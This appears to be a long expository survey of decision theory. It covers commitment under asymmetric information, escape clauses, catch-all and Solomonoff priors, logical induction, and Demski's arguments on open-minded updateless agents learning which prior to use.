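Suppose the investor cannot tell whether a borrower is rich or poor. If only the rich borrower offered an interest rate of 0.5, the poor one would copy her and default. Both could offer 0.5 to an investor who allows for this risk. If 80 per cent of borrowers are rich, he invests 0.2, the rich borrower repays and gains 0.1, and the poor one defaults and gains 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. But a rich borrower could instead offer a rate just below 0.2. If the investor trusted her to repay, he would invest almost as much as before and her gain would rise to about 0.16. A poor borrower would lose slightly by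 making the same offer, because she never pays the interest and would receive a little less investment. The investor should therefore conclude that anyone who offers the lower rate is rich. Rich borrowers would then switch to that rate, so the two types would no longer both offer 0.5.

Li proves that once we rule out beliefs that ignore this kind of inference, every borrower offers the rate that the poorest possible borrower would offer and gains 0.083. The rich borrower loses two thirds of what her commitment power would be worth if others could see it. Information about borrowers helps only if it rules out the worst case. With a credit rating, for example, each borrower gets the terms that suit the weakest borrower with the same rating.

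Li's borrowers differ in their assets, not in their readiness to reconsider, but similar reasoning can apply to agents that make promises. If others cannot tell an agent that would almost never revise its promise from one that would do so at the first new idea, both may get the terms that suit the second agent. Closed-mindedness then gives no advantage unless the agent can prove it. However, Li's result comes from a single transaction, and earlier models of repeated dealings between the same parties reached the opposite conclusion.

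### Commitments with stated exceptions

An agent might combine firmness with flexibility by stating in advance when it will depart from its policy, and such conditions can make commitments more useful. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains that no unconditional commitment by one player leads to mutual cooperation. Cooperation becomes stable if both players commit to cooperating on condition that the other does too. However, to use such conditions, the players have to reveal their commitment strategies or even their source code, which may be impractical.

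Exceptions can do harm if others expect the agent to abuse them. *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (Obstfeld, 1991) examines governments that promise to keep their exchange rate fixed except in a crisis. A binding rule that specifies which shocks count as a crisis is often better than an unconditional promise or complete discretion. But a government usually decides for itself whether to use the exception, and only the political damage from devaluing deters it.

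In Obstfeld's model, workers set their wages in advance, and they ask for more if they expect a devaluation. High wages reduce employment, which makes devaluing more attractive to the government. Its gain from devaluing is proportional to (φ + k + u)², where φ is the devaluation that workers expect, k is the usual shortfall in employment and u is a shock that reduces employment further. Suppose the gain equals this square, k is 1 and the political penalty for devaluing is 9. If workers expect no devaluation, the government devalues only when u is above 2. If they expect a devaluation of 2, it devalues after any positive shock. Fear of a devaluation therefore makes one more likely, and the country can end up far worse off than if the exchange rate had been irrevocably fixed.

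An open-minded agent has something like an escape clause that reads "unless I think of something that would have led me to choose differently". Other agents cannot easily check whether this condition holds. Obstfeld's argument suggests that they may protect themselves against a revision in ways that make a revision more likely, even if the agent always uses the clause honestly. A closed-minded agent with a list of exceptions avoids this problem if others can observe the events on the list, but the list cannot include anything the agent hasn't thought of.

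Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, propose a way to make detailed terms believable without requiring others to understand the agent. Before each action, an AI agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action will respect the contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and performs the action only if the proof is valid. The Airlock's software is open, so the parties inspect that software instead of the agent's reasoning. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the terms hold throughout, even if the agent is malicious, provided that the contract's model of the world covers what happens.

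In the paper's main example, a travel agency's agent arranges a three-night trip for a family. The agent may commit at most €2,000, send a passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The Airlock holds a fee of €300, which it pays out once the agent proves that the hotels are booked and the visa granted. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the family gets the €300 back. These exceptions don't weaken the commitment, because neither side can invoke them at will.

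Under such a contract the agent can change its plans, its prior and its other views, and the family doesn't need to know how it revises its policy. But the contract itself is closed-minded. If the country abolishes its visa requirement and the consulate stops issuing visas, the agent can never prove that it obtained one, so the agency goes unpaid even though it arranged everything the family needed. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing an agreement cannot fix the wrong terms. Human contracts often allow renegotiation for this reason.

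Leskelä finds a similar trade-off in commitment devices generally. Simple automatic mechanisms, such as a system that launches nuclear missiles in response to sensor readings, are the easiest for outsiders to understand, but they respond badly to events their builders did not foresee. For example, weather anomalies have nearly caused mistaken launches. Crude mechanisms also suit threats better than cooperation, which often involves terms too complex for them. More sophisticated commitments may require the other side to help verify them. A trading partner has a reason to help, but the target of a threat can refuse to listen.

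### When an open-minded agent would close its mind

An open-minded agent normally has reason to defer to its more aware self. Macé and colleagues think it would want to become closed-minded only if at least one of three conditions holds.

- Open-mindedness takes more computation. With a revised prior of 0.2, reconsidering gains Alice 1 in expectation, so it isn't worthwhile if working out the new prior and policy costs her more than that.
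- The agent expects that it might not endorse its later beliefs or preferences, for example because it is about to meet a skilled propagandist.
- Others respond differently to an agent that might change its policy.

None of these conditions is sufficient. To see this for the third, suppose Alice already knows about both types of predictor. The normal type can simulate a fixed policy but not a changeable one, so he assumes that an open-minded Alice will swerve, and he dares. If she stays open-minded, her best option is to swerve and get −1. If she gives the crazy type a probability of 0.05, a fixed policy of daring has an expected payoff of −0.5, so she should adopt it. If she gives the crazy type a probability of 0.2, the expected payoff falls to −2, so she should stay open-minded and swerve, even though others would take a fixed policy more seriously.

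These figures include only the possibilities Alice has thought of. If there is another type of opponent against whom daring is a mistake, closing her mind is worth less than −0.5, but she cannot work out how much less. She could limit the damage by fixing her policy only for a single encounter, or for a set period like the 30 days of the travel contract, and allowing herself to reconsider afterwards.

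## Starting with a prior that covers everything

An agent whose prior already covered every possibility would never have to choose between revising a commitment and keeping it. A new idea would only help it describe in more detail something it had allowed for from the start. Such a prior could set aside some probability for "something else", or it could give weight to every hypothesis that a computer program could express.

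### "Something else"

When the tenant gave 0.6 to a higher rent and 0.4 to an unchanged one, she left no probability for a sale. She could instead have given them 0.45 and 0.30 and kept 0.25 for the catch-all, the proposition that neither is true. When the idea of a sale occurs to her, she can split the 0.25 into, say, 0.15 for a sale and 0.10 for whatever she still hasn't thought of. Her other probabilities stay the same, and if the landlord writes that he has sold the flat, she can condition on the news in the usual way.

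*The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, 2024) argues that orthodox Bayesianism has always required a catch-all. The paper takes orthodox Bayesianism to be the view that a rational agent's beliefs obey the laws of probability, that the agent learns by conditioning, and that the whole space of possibilities represents what is necessarily true. What is necessarily true doesn't change when somebody has a new idea, so the space cannot grow. The laws of probability also require an agent with an opinion about a proposition to have one about its negation. Anyone who gives a probability to "the rent will rise or stay the same" must therefore give one to "it will do neither".

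In de Canson's example, a person holding a wrapped book thinks it is a novel or a collection of poems, and has never heard of short stories. If it occurs to him that poems can be in prose or in verse, everyone agrees that he has refined a possibility he already had. If he thinks of short stories, most authors say that his space of possibilities has expanded. On de Canson's refinement view, both cases are refinements, because the person had lumped together all books that are neither novels nor poems and can now tell one kind from the rest. Steele and Stefánsson reject this view but concede that it is more elegant than theirs.

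The refinement view describes what changes when awareness grows, but it doesn't determine the new probabilities. The film-goer who realised that the language might be easy or hard was also refining her possibilities, and she had good reason to raise her probability for a thriller. The tenant therefore cannot assume that the probability of a sale comes only out of "something else" and that the probabilities of the two rents stay the same.

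### What a catch-all predicts

Critics of catch-alls ask how anyone could assign a probability to a proposition without knowing its content, and how probable the evidence would be if the proposition were true. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, a thesis on awareness growth, shows why the second question matters with an example from the philosophers Wenmackers and Romeijn. A food inspector tests five restaurant dishes for salmonella. Each dish tests positive with probability 0.2 if the restaurant breaks the hygiene rules and 0.01 if it follows them. All five test positive, which has a probability of 0.2⁵ = 0.00032 in the first case and 0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰ in the second. If the inspector started with a probability of 0.5 for each case, she is now almost certain that the restaurant breaks the rules.

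Suppose she had instead given them 0.45 each and kept 0.1 for something else. Let x be the probability of five positive tests if something else is going on. Her probability that the restaurant breaks the rules is then

(0.45 × 0.00032) / (0.45 × 0.00032 + 0.45 × 10⁻¹⁰ + 0.1x).

This is almost 1 if x is 0, about 0.59 if x is 0.001, and about 0.0014 if x is 1. The catch-all does not determine which value of x she should use.

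Wenmackers and Romeijn respond by leaving both the prior of the catch-all and x indefinite. The inspector can still say that a breach of the rules is 3.2 million times as probable as compliance. If she then realizes that her test kit may be contaminated, so that every test would come out positive, she gives this possibility a prior as though she had considered it from the start. If that prior is the same as the prior of a breach, contamination ends up 1/0.00032 = 3,125 times as probable as a breach.

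Their method also avoids a problem raised by the philosopher John Earman, which is that if each new theory takes its probability from a fixed reserve, later theories get less and less, until they start too low to have a chance. The contaminated-kit explanation started with the same probability as its rivals and ended with more. But the inspector now has only ratios between the explanations she has thought of, and an agent that chooses its policy by those ratios leaves the catch-all out of the decision. An open-minded updateless agent also gives a new explanation the prior it should have had, so this kind of catch-all is not an alternative to revising the prior.

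De Canson replies to the critics that we can sometimes judge how probable a catch-all is without being able to say what it contains. If the person with the wrapped book knows that his friend loves experimental literature, he has good reason to think that the book is neither a novel nor poems. A physicist who knows how many successful theories later proved false can be confident that the true theory is one nobody has yet formulated. Ordinary propositions can be just as obscure as catch-alls. A layperson told that the candidates for a fundamental theory are supersymmetry and quantum gravity understands neither any better than "some other theory".

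Romanovskiy accepts that the history of science may justify a high probability for unknown fundamental theories, but doubts that similar grounds exist everywhere. Researchers know a great deal about syphilis without knowing whether it reached Europe from the Americas, and the fate of old theories of matter is weak evidence about whether they have overlooked an explanation. Whether anyone can estimate the probability of the evidence under a catch-all also depends on the case. When a woman takes a pregnancy test, the alternative to "she is pregnant" is clear, and the test's false positive rate gives the probability of a positive result if she is not. Nobody can say how probable a particular particle decay would be if the Standard Model, the current theory of elementary particles, were false in some way that no one has imagined. De Canson's examples show that catch-alls are sometimes usable,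 which is enough to defend orthodox Bayesianism against the charge that they are always defective, but an agent that has to commit itself needs one that is usable in its own case.

The agent also needs to know how valuable each policy would be if the catch-all were true. Suppose the agent in the counterfactual mugging gives probability 0.2 to having missed something about the situation. If it has missed nothing, a policy of paying is better by $450. It should therefore pay unless "something else" favours refusing by more than $1,800 on average, since 0.8 × 450 = 0.2 × 1,800. No-mega favours refusing by only $1,000, so the agent would pay even if the whole 0.2 belonged to No-mega. But some other being might offer more for refusing, or might punish it. If the agent has no idea which way the unknown possibilities point, it may treat them as cancelling out, and then it makes the same commitment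 as an agent with no catch-all. If it later thinks of one of those possibilities, it can give that part of the catch-all a definite value, and it must again decide whether to change its policy.

Another doubt is whether everyone has a catch-all to begin with. Romanovskiy imagines Liudmila, who is guessing where she will be taken for an anniversary dinner and has thought of an Indonesian, a Surinamese and an Italian restaurant. If she gave these three possibilities a total probability of 1, it seems she would have to accept a bet in which she loses everything she owns if dinner is anywhere else. She would surely refuse. But the offer includes the words "anywhere else", so her refusal shows only that she has a catch-all after hearing the offer.

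### The probability of something new

When similar situations recur, an agent can use experience to estimate a probability for the catch-all. Schipper's formula, for example, gave a 0.3 chance that the landlord's tenth letter would raise a new matter. Even before the first letter arrives, the tenant can form beliefs about whether the third letter will concern the same matter as the first, because the tenant can describe this event by referring only to when the letters arrive.

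With the earlier values, α = ½ and θ = 1, her second letter raises a new matter with probability 1.5/2 = 0.75. Repeating the calculation for the third letter gives a probability for every possible pattern:

| First three letters | Probability |
|---|---|
| all on one matter | 0.125 |
| first and second on one matter, third on another | 0.125 |
| first and third on one matter, second on another | 0.125 |
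| second and third on one matter, first on another | 0.125 |
| three different matters | 0.5 |

The three patterns with one repetition are equally likely. This is the main assumption behind the method, that the order in which repetitions and novelties occur makes no difference. (The first row has the same value only because of the choice of α and θ.)

Schipper illustrates the rule with an urn that contains a black ball of weight θ. The chance of drawing a ball is proportional to its weight, and drawing black means that something new has happened. The black ball is then returned with a second black ball of weight α and a ball in a new colour of weight 1 − α. A coloured ball is returned with another ball of the same colour, of weight 1. The total weight of black therefore grows with each novelty, which avoids Earman's shrinking reserve. Suppose θ = 1 and α = 0.5. If nine letters have raised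 nine different matters, the chance that the tenth raises another is 5.5/10 = 0.55. If all nine concerned the same matter, it is 1.5/10 = 0.15. Under the rule that the mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838, with α = 0 and θ = 1, it is 0.1 in both cases.

A tenant who has such a probability can add a rule for novelty to her policy, such as "if a letter raises something new, wait a week before replying". An updateless agent could similarly commit from the start to reopening its policy whenever a new kind of possibility turns up, if reopening has served it well in the past. Even with such a rule, the agent still has to respond to each surprise when it comes.

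### A prior over all programs

A universal prior dispenses with the catch-all by listing the possibilities themselves. Ray Solomonoff developed the idea in the 1960s as a general method of prediction. Suppose an agent receives a sequence of ones and zeros, for example 1 for every year in which the rent rises and 0 for every other year. A hypothesis, ν, is a program that takes coin tosses as input and prints such a sequence, and ν(x) is the probability that its output begins with x. As *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) defines it, the Solomonoff prior adds up all these hypotheses:

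ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x).

Here K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν on some fixed universal computer, one that can run any program. A 10-bit hypothesis has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit hypothesis has a weight of about one in a million. "The rent rises every year" takes a much shorter program than a list of a thousand irregular rises and pauses. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives another form of the prior, which adds up 2^(−length) for every program whose output begins with x. That sum is the chance that a computer running a random program prints x first.

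The main attraction of the mixture is that it dominates each of its members. The sum contains the term for any hypothesis μ in the class, and no term is negative, so

ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x).

We can measure the loss of a prediction as −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened. Taking logarithms of the inequality shows that the mixture's total loss exceeds that of μ by at most K(μ) bits. If the true rule takes 100 bits to write down, an agent that doesn't know it at the start loses at most 100 bits more than one that does, however long the sequence runs. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) derives the same kind of bound from the length of the rival's program. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), which defends the approach, emphasises a related bound that holds for every sequence of observations, although its size depends on how much information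 the rival predictor has about the sequence.

No-mega, a crazy driver and a landlord who sells are all in this prior from the beginning, as long as some program can simulate them. An ideal agent with this prior could choose its policy once, after considering every computable possibility, and no later idea would be new to it.

### What the universal prior leaves out

No agent can compute this prior. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents a short version of the underlying argument, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave in 1963. For any agent that computes its predictions, we can build a sequence by always choosing as the next bit the one the agent considers less likely (or 1 in a tie). A computer can produce this sequence, but the agent never gives the correct bit a probability above ½, so it never learns the pattern. Its prior must therefore give zero weight to the hypothesis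 that produces the sequence, because even a tiny positive weight would have limited its total loss. Every agent that anyone could build thus gives zero weight to at least one computable hypothesis.

Solomonoff's prior avoids Putnam's argument because it can only be approximated. A computer can produce a rising series of estimates that get arbitrarily close to ξ(x), but an agent that has to act must stop at one of them. Sterkenburg points out that if the agent uses a computable rule to decide when to stop, the rule and the estimates together form a computable predictor, so Putnam's argument applies again.

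Even the ideal prior omits worlds that no program can simulate or approximate. It is hard to say whether such worlds exist in nature, but other agents provide an example. AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's model of a perfectly intelligent agent, predicts with Solomonoff's mixture and chooses the actions with the best expected results. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that although the mixture belongs to its own class of hypotheses, AIXI is not in that class. An AIXI agent's prior therefore does not cover worlds that contain another AIXI agent. This omission is serious for the study of commitments, which matter most in dealings with other capable agents.

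The weights also depend on the choice of universal computer. Any such computer can simulate any other, so changing it alters the length of each program by at most a constant. But the constant can be large, and Sterkenburg notes that two universal priors can differ by an arbitrarily large factor in the probability they give to a particular sequence. For an updateful agent, evidence often makes up for a poor choice of starting weights, but an updateless agent keeps judging its policies by those weights, whatever it later observes. In the counterfactual mugging, one choice of computer could put No-mega's probability above 9/29 and another could put it below.

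A real agent might settle for a good approximation of the ideal predictor. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) shows that such an approximation can work well on average and still fail badly in particular worlds. Let η be the number of bits by which the approximate predictor's expected loss exceeds the ideal predictor's. Averaged over worlds according to the prior, approximation adds an error of at most the order of η. In a single world whose shortest program has K bits, it can add an error on the order of η × 2^K. For η = 0.01 and K = 20, that is about 10,000. The ideal predictor's error in the same world is on the order of 20.

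The proof uses a predictor that copies the ideal one except after a very improbable opening sequence, when it guesses at random for a long time. This barely reduces its average accuracy because the opening almost never occurs, but it ruins the predictions in a world that begins this way. The approximate agent nominally allows for that world but has no useful expectations about it, which is much like never having conceived of it.

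### Possibilities the agent has not worked out

De Canson considers an apparent counterexample to the refinement view. Suppose the person with the wrapped book is convinced that every book must be either a novel or a book of poems. To him "neither" is a contradiction, so he has no catch-all to refine when he hears of short stories. De Canson answers that this person has misjudged what is logically possible. His case therefore belongs to the older problem of logical omniscience. Orthodox Bayesianism requires agents to be certain of every necessary truth, and no real agent is.

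Universal priors turn unawareness into much the same problem. An agent could list every program up to a certain length, including one that simulates No-mega, without having worked out what that program does. When the agent later thinks of No-mega, it has carried out a computation, or found a better description of something already on its list, without receiving any evidence about the world.

In *Theorems and Unawareness*, Galanis (2007) shows how this kind of ignorance can distort an agent's view of what others know. In the model, knowing the theorem "if A, then B" means ruling out every state in which A is true and B is false. Holmes knows that the dog did not bark and that it would have barked at an intruder, so he knows that nobody came. Watson wonders whether there was an intruder but has not thought about the dog or the theorem. In the lattice of Heifetz and colleagues, Watson would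 still recognise that if nobody came, Holmes knows it. Galanis finds this implausible because Watson isn't aware of any theorem that would let anyone find out. In Galanis's model, Watson concludes that Holmes doesn't know. An agent in Watson's position could similarly underestimate how much a predictor can work out about its policy.

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to statements that an agent has not had time to prove or refute. *Logical Induction* (2016) presents an algorithm that gives a probability to every statement in a formal language and improves these probabilities as it computes. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains the method using a stock market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the agent's probability is the price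 at which it will buy or sell. The one condition on the prices is, roughly, that no trading strategy that runs reasonably fast and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits from them.

Suppose a long series of statements has no pattern that the agent has time to detect, but one in ten of them is true. If the prices stayed at 0.5, a trader could profit by selling every share, so this condition requires the prices to approach 0.1. By the same reasoning, the agent learns to predict many patterns long before it can prove the individual statements. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that logical induction also gives sensible probabilities to statements that can be neither proved nor refuted, because it values shares across all the worlds consistent with the basic rules of "and", "or" and "not".

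Logical induction thus lets a bounded agent hold opinions about claims whose consequences it hasn't worked out, but it doesn't ensure that those opinions are accurate when the agent has to commit. Its guarantees describe what happens as the agent keeps computing, and the probability of a particular statement may be far off on any given day. An updateless agent would also have to decide which day's probabilities to use as its prior. If it uses the first day's, it commits in almost complete ignorance, but if it waits, its prior will reflect whatever it has computed in the meantime, which may include the fact that Omega is betting on.

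### Lizard World

A wide prior also has a drawback that would remain if computing it cost nothing. The decision theorist Abram Demski explains it in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (UDT is updateless decision theory). Suppose an agent starts with probability ½ of living on Earth, where Omega will make its usual offer, and ½ of living in Lizard World. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake, and they reward anyone whose policy is to behave as an updateful agent would, which includes refusing Omega. If the reward is $1,000, the agent's two policies are worth:

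- paying Omega: ½ × 450 = 225
- refusing Omega: ½ × 1,000 = 500

The agent therefore refuses, even if it has lived on Earth for decades and has overwhelming evidence that it is not in Lizard World, because Lizard World still has probability ½ in its prior. A lower prior probability helps only if the reward is not too large. If the probability were one in a thousand, the agent would still refuse if the lizards offered more than 450 × 999 = $449,550, and a universal prior includes worlds with rewards of that size and far larger ones. It also includes worlds that reward the opposite behaviour, but nothing guarantees that the two kinds cancel out.

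No-mega caused trouble because the agent had left it out of its prior, but including a possibility can also cause trouble, as Lizard World does. Demski argues that an agent needs a broad prior to learn what sort of world it is in, but that an updateless agent with such a prior will probably fail to learn because it will keep obeying imaginary lizards.

A defender of updateless choice can reply that the agent made no mistake, because its prior made Lizard World as likely as Earth and refusing Omega a good deal. Demski agrees that this follows if the agent trusts its prior, but a reason that comes from the prior is only as good as the prior. Someone who adopts a very broad prior to avoid missing anything need not believe in everything it contains. Even the defender of updatelessness in the essay's imagined dialogue would not build an AI with Solomonoff's prior, because such an AI would sacrifice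 things people care about for the sake of worlds they don't believe in.

In the discussion that followed, one reader asked why this should be a special problem for updateless agents, since an ordinary Bayesian might also give a high probability to a god who never intervenes on Earth but rewards people after death for not eating apples, and so never eat one. The reader suggested that the prior is at fault in both cases, and that a reasonable prior would give such beings very little weight.

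Demski answered that updateless agents have this problem as well as the problem of the lizards. An updateful agent can limit the influence of strange hypotheses by lowering their probability when they predict the evidence badly, or by starting with a prior that penalises complicated stories. Other people can also correct its estimates of how well its actions will turn out. These methods help an updateless agent little. Evidence and correction don't change the prior weight of Lizard World. A penalty for complexity may not make that weight small either, because the lizards may reward the same behaviour in many worlds, in which case the hypothesis doesn't have to specify Earth.

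The apple-hating god is a less favourable case for Demski's answer than Lizard World. Since the god never intervenes, no observation counts against its existence, and an updateful agent has to rely on its prior just as an updateless one does. The two agents differ in how they treat worlds that the evidence rules out. An updateful agent can ignore Lizard World once it sees that it is on Earth, but an updateless agent must still consider every world it might once have been in.

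The better prior the reader suggests would therefore have to be broad enough for the agent to learn from, while giving all the worlds like Lizard World too little combined weight to change the agent's policy. Demski regards it as an open problem whether such a prior exists, and would rather let the agent learn which prior to use.

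## Learning which prior is right

Demski wants an agent to be able to learn which prior it should use, even if it stays updateless about other things. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* takes the term "open-minded" from Macé and colleagues but applies it more widely, to agents whose prior can change in response to some of what they learn. A member of Macé's group commented under the essay that their original proposal covered only two reasons for revising a prior: becoming aware of new possibilities, and reflecting on the principles for setting priors. Under that proposal, even decades of evidence about which world an agent lives in give it no reason to change its prior, but Demski thinks such evidence sometimes should.

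### The same coin every week

Demski begins with a version of the counterfactual mugging that never ends. Omega tosses a fair coin once. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100 every week from then on. If it lands heads, Omega works out what the agent would have done on tails and gives it $10,000 for each week it would have paid. The coin has landed tails, and the agent can afford $100 a week.

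By the agent's prior, a policy of paying in any given week is worth ½ × (−100) + ½ × 10,000 = 4,950 dollars. This figure is the same in week 100 as in week 1 (ignoring any discount for later payments), so an updateless agent that pays once will pay for as long as Omega keeps asking. Demski expects many readers to be happy with the first few payments but to feel foolish by the hundredth, when they have given up $10,000 for the sake of a world in which the coin landed heads, which never happened. Anyone who still feels comfortable can imagine that Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin, so that the world in which Omega pays out was never logically possible.

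Several readers found the example unconvincing. One would gladly have paid for fifty years, and another saw no real difference between repeated muggings and a single mugging with a larger payment. They have a point, because repetition changes neither the odds nor the ratio of prize to payment. Demski later conceded that the example mostly persuades people who already share his intuition.

His other, stronger argument is that the agent's prior in a thought experiment comes from the description of the problem, whereas a real agent has to learn from experience that Omega exists, keeps its word and uses fair coins. The real agent's prior must also contain no possibility, such as Lizard World, that outweighs Omega's offer. To get the right answer in such problems, updateless decision theory therefore relies on learning, but it does not ensure that the agent learns.

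### Two conditions for learning

Demski proposes two conditions that would ensure it. Let P₀ be the agent's starting prior, and let Pₙ be the probabilities it would have if it conditioned on its first n observations.

- Learning-UDT: for every n, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions are best by Pₙ.
- Eventual Learning: at each time t, the agent follows the policy that is best by P_f(t), where f(t) keeps growing without limit.

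Learning-UDT applies to P₀ and all the later probabilities, so an agent can satisfy it only if the same actions end up being best under all of them. This never happens in the repeated mugging, because paying every week is best under P₀, while refusing is best under any Pₙ that takes account of the tails. In these terms, the open problem from Lizard World is whether any broad prior satisfies Learning-UDT.

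Eventual Learning lets the agent replace its first prior. Suppose it always uses the probabilities it would have had a year ago. If Omega asks for payment every week over the same coin toss, the agent pays for the first 52 weeks and then stops, because its prior now includes the fact that the coin landed tails. But if Omega tosses a new coin each week, the agent keeps paying, since its prior never includes the result of that week's toss. By then it has also had time to learn that Omega is honest. Demski wants an agent like this, which eventually acts on the facts it learns but still does well in ordinary counterfactual muggings.

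The condition does not determine how long the delay should be. With no delay, f(t) = t, and the agent is updateful. With a delay of a thousand years, it is effectively updateless. Demski does not fully endorse Eventual Learning as a requirement of rationality, and uses it mainly to show how easily an updateless agent can fail to learn.

A later reviewer of the essay wrote that no agent can learn and also remain perfectly faithful to its first prior. The reviewer thought agents should stick to their prior about physical facts but learn about logical ones. Such an agent would presumably pay forever when Omega uses a coin, but eventually stop paying when Omega uses a digit of π.

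### Whether a learning agent is consistent

An agent that learns in this way is dynamically inconsistent. Before the toss, the agent with a one-year delay can foresee that it will stop paying in week 53. By its prior before the toss, each week of refusal loses 4,950 dollars, so it would want to commit itself to keep paying, even though updateless choice was supposed to make such commitments unnecessary.

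Demski attributes this objection to an imagined critic, who adds that an updateless agent ignores what it has observed only when it has a good reason to. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives an example that supports the critic. Omega uses a biased coin, and every possible bias is equally likely. Before the toss that counts, Omega shows the agent some practice tosses. As usual, Omega asks for money on tails and pays ten times as much on heads if the agent would have paid on tails.

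Suppose Omega bases its prediction on what the agent would do after seeing these particular practice tosses. The agent should then estimate the bias from them and pay only if the chance of tails is below 10/11. Ten tails in ten practice tosses give an estimate of 11/12, so it should refuse. It learns about the coin as an updateful agent would, though it still ignores the result of the final toss. Suppose instead that Omega awards the prize with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, across all the practice tosses it might have seen. Paying after ten tails then also raises the chance of a prize in the cases where the coin favours heads, and the agent should pay regardless of which practice tosses it saw. An updateless agent therefore learns from evidence by default, and stops only when someone rewards it for what it would have done on different evidence.

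Demski answers, as he did about Lizard World, that such a reason is only as good as the prior it comes from. He also questioned the claim that updateless agents are stable. In 2024 he knew of no theorem showing that such an agent would never want to rewrite itself to follow another decision theory, and he thought that an agent with a very broad prior probably would want to, out of ignorance.

Demski and colleagues have since proved the first theorems of this kind. They assume that the agent's results depend only on what it does, not on how it came to do it. For any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, another policy then produces the same behaviour without any rewriting and is worth exactly as much. An updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once therefore never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Proving the same for an agent that chooses its actions one at a time takes stronger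 assumptions. The agent must know how good its best later action will be before it knows what that action is.

These theorems strengthen the critic's case, but they evaluate every policy by the agent's own prior. By that standard, an agent that gives Lizard World a probability of ½ has no more wish to change than one with a sensible prior. Demski and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with limited time to think starts with a terrible prior, such as the first day's probabilities in logical induction. They hope to find conditions under which such an agent would act as if it had learned better whenever that was to its advantage, but have not yet found them. According to his mentor profile at MATS, a research training programme, Demski has more recently given such questions lower priority and turned to trust between updateful agents.

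### Doubting one's own prior

The critic also argues that an agent has no choice but to trust its own prior. The philosopher Ben Levinstein showed that an agent that rates possible beliefs by how useful they would be for its later decisions tends to rate its own highest. Demski replies that this holds only for beliefs the agent can write out in full. Alice can think that Bob's opinion about the weather is better than hers because he has seen the forecast, even though she doesn't know what his opinion is. She can think the same about the opinion she will hold tomorrow.

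The critic could accept this and still see no need to replace the prior. Alice can treat Bob's opinion as one more observation, and a good policy will already specify how to respond to it. But to choose that policy, she would have to consider every opinion Bob might have. If his beliefs are at least as detailed as hers, she may be unable to represent them within her own. Demski and colleagues find the same difficulty in logical induction. At any time, the agent has probabilities for only finitely many statements, and a statement listing all those probabilities would be far longer than any of those statements, so it would not be among them. A bounded agent may therefore have to replace its prior where an ideal agent could plan for every case.

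In Demski's main example, we know exactly what people value and can build an updateless AI that pursues it, but we still have to give it a prior. Because of worlds like Lizard World, we would rather give it our own prior than a very broad one, but we don't know precisely what ours is. Suppose we have narrowed it down to two candidates, P and Q, and the AI could easily find out which is ours. If it splits its confidence evenly between them and never updates, it may settle on a policy that is excellent by Q and catastrophic by P. We would want it to learn which candidate is right before it chooses a policy. Demski thinks people are in the same position as this AI, because they are still working out which prior they endorse.

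This requires a standard for priors other than accuracy. Once the coin has landed tails, the most accurate prior gives tails a probability of 1. If learning the right prior meant moving towards that one, it would just be ordinary updating, and the agent would never pay Omega. Demski wants ½ to count as the right prior for the coin even after it has landed. He counts a toss as fair if it fits naturally into a series of tosses that come up heads about half the time and show no other pattern the agent could exploit. This works for coins, but it is much harder to say which series Lizard World belongs to, and Demski has no general account of which priors an agent should endorse.

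### Puppies and rainbows

One reader doubted that the AI would need a special rule to learn which candidate prior is right, since an ordinary updateless policy can include finding the answer and acting on it. In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski agrees that this sometimes works and shows when it does not. He describes the problem in terms of values instead of priors, but thinks the two are interchangeable, because we can treat "people value puppies" as one more fact about the world that a prior has to cover.

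Suppose that people ultimately value either puppies or rainbows, with probability ½ each, and that an AI can tell which within three seconds of starting up. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows. Filling it with puppies is worth 90 if people value puppies, because puppies are harder to make. The wrong choice is worth nothing. Making whatever people value is worth ½ × 100 + ½ × 90 = 95 in expectation, while making only rainbows is worth 50, so even an updateless AI learns which one people value and makes it.

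Suppose that these values extend to worlds other than the actual one. If people value rainbows, then they value just as much the rainbows that the AI would have made if they had valued puppies. Demski calls such hypotheses nosy neighbours.

| Policy | Values limited to the actual world | Values that extend to both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Only puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Only rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| What people value in each world | 95 | 95 |
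| The opposite in each world | 0 | 95 |

Making only rainbows now has the highest expected value, ½ × (100 + 100) = 100. An ordinary updateless AI will therefore make rainbows even after it is certain that people value puppies. This happens only if the values are very nosy. If people valued what happens in the other world at a fraction k of what happens in their own, making only rainbows would be worth 50 + 50k, which exceeds 95 only if k is above 0.9.

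People might value puppies even in a world that does not exist, because someone in the actual world could simulate it in detail and they might care about what happens in the simulation. Mathematics also contains descriptions of both worlds, whether or not anyone simulates them. A person who cares about the patterns in the Game of Life, a simple set of rules for cells on a grid, even when no computer is running it, has values of this kind. Nosiness can also come from beliefs. If Omega simulates the rainbow world and creates or destroys real puppies depending on what it sees, anyone who values puppies has a reason to care what the AI would do there. Demski could remove the problem by giving nosy hypotheses zero probability, but he is reluctant to because human values may be nosy.

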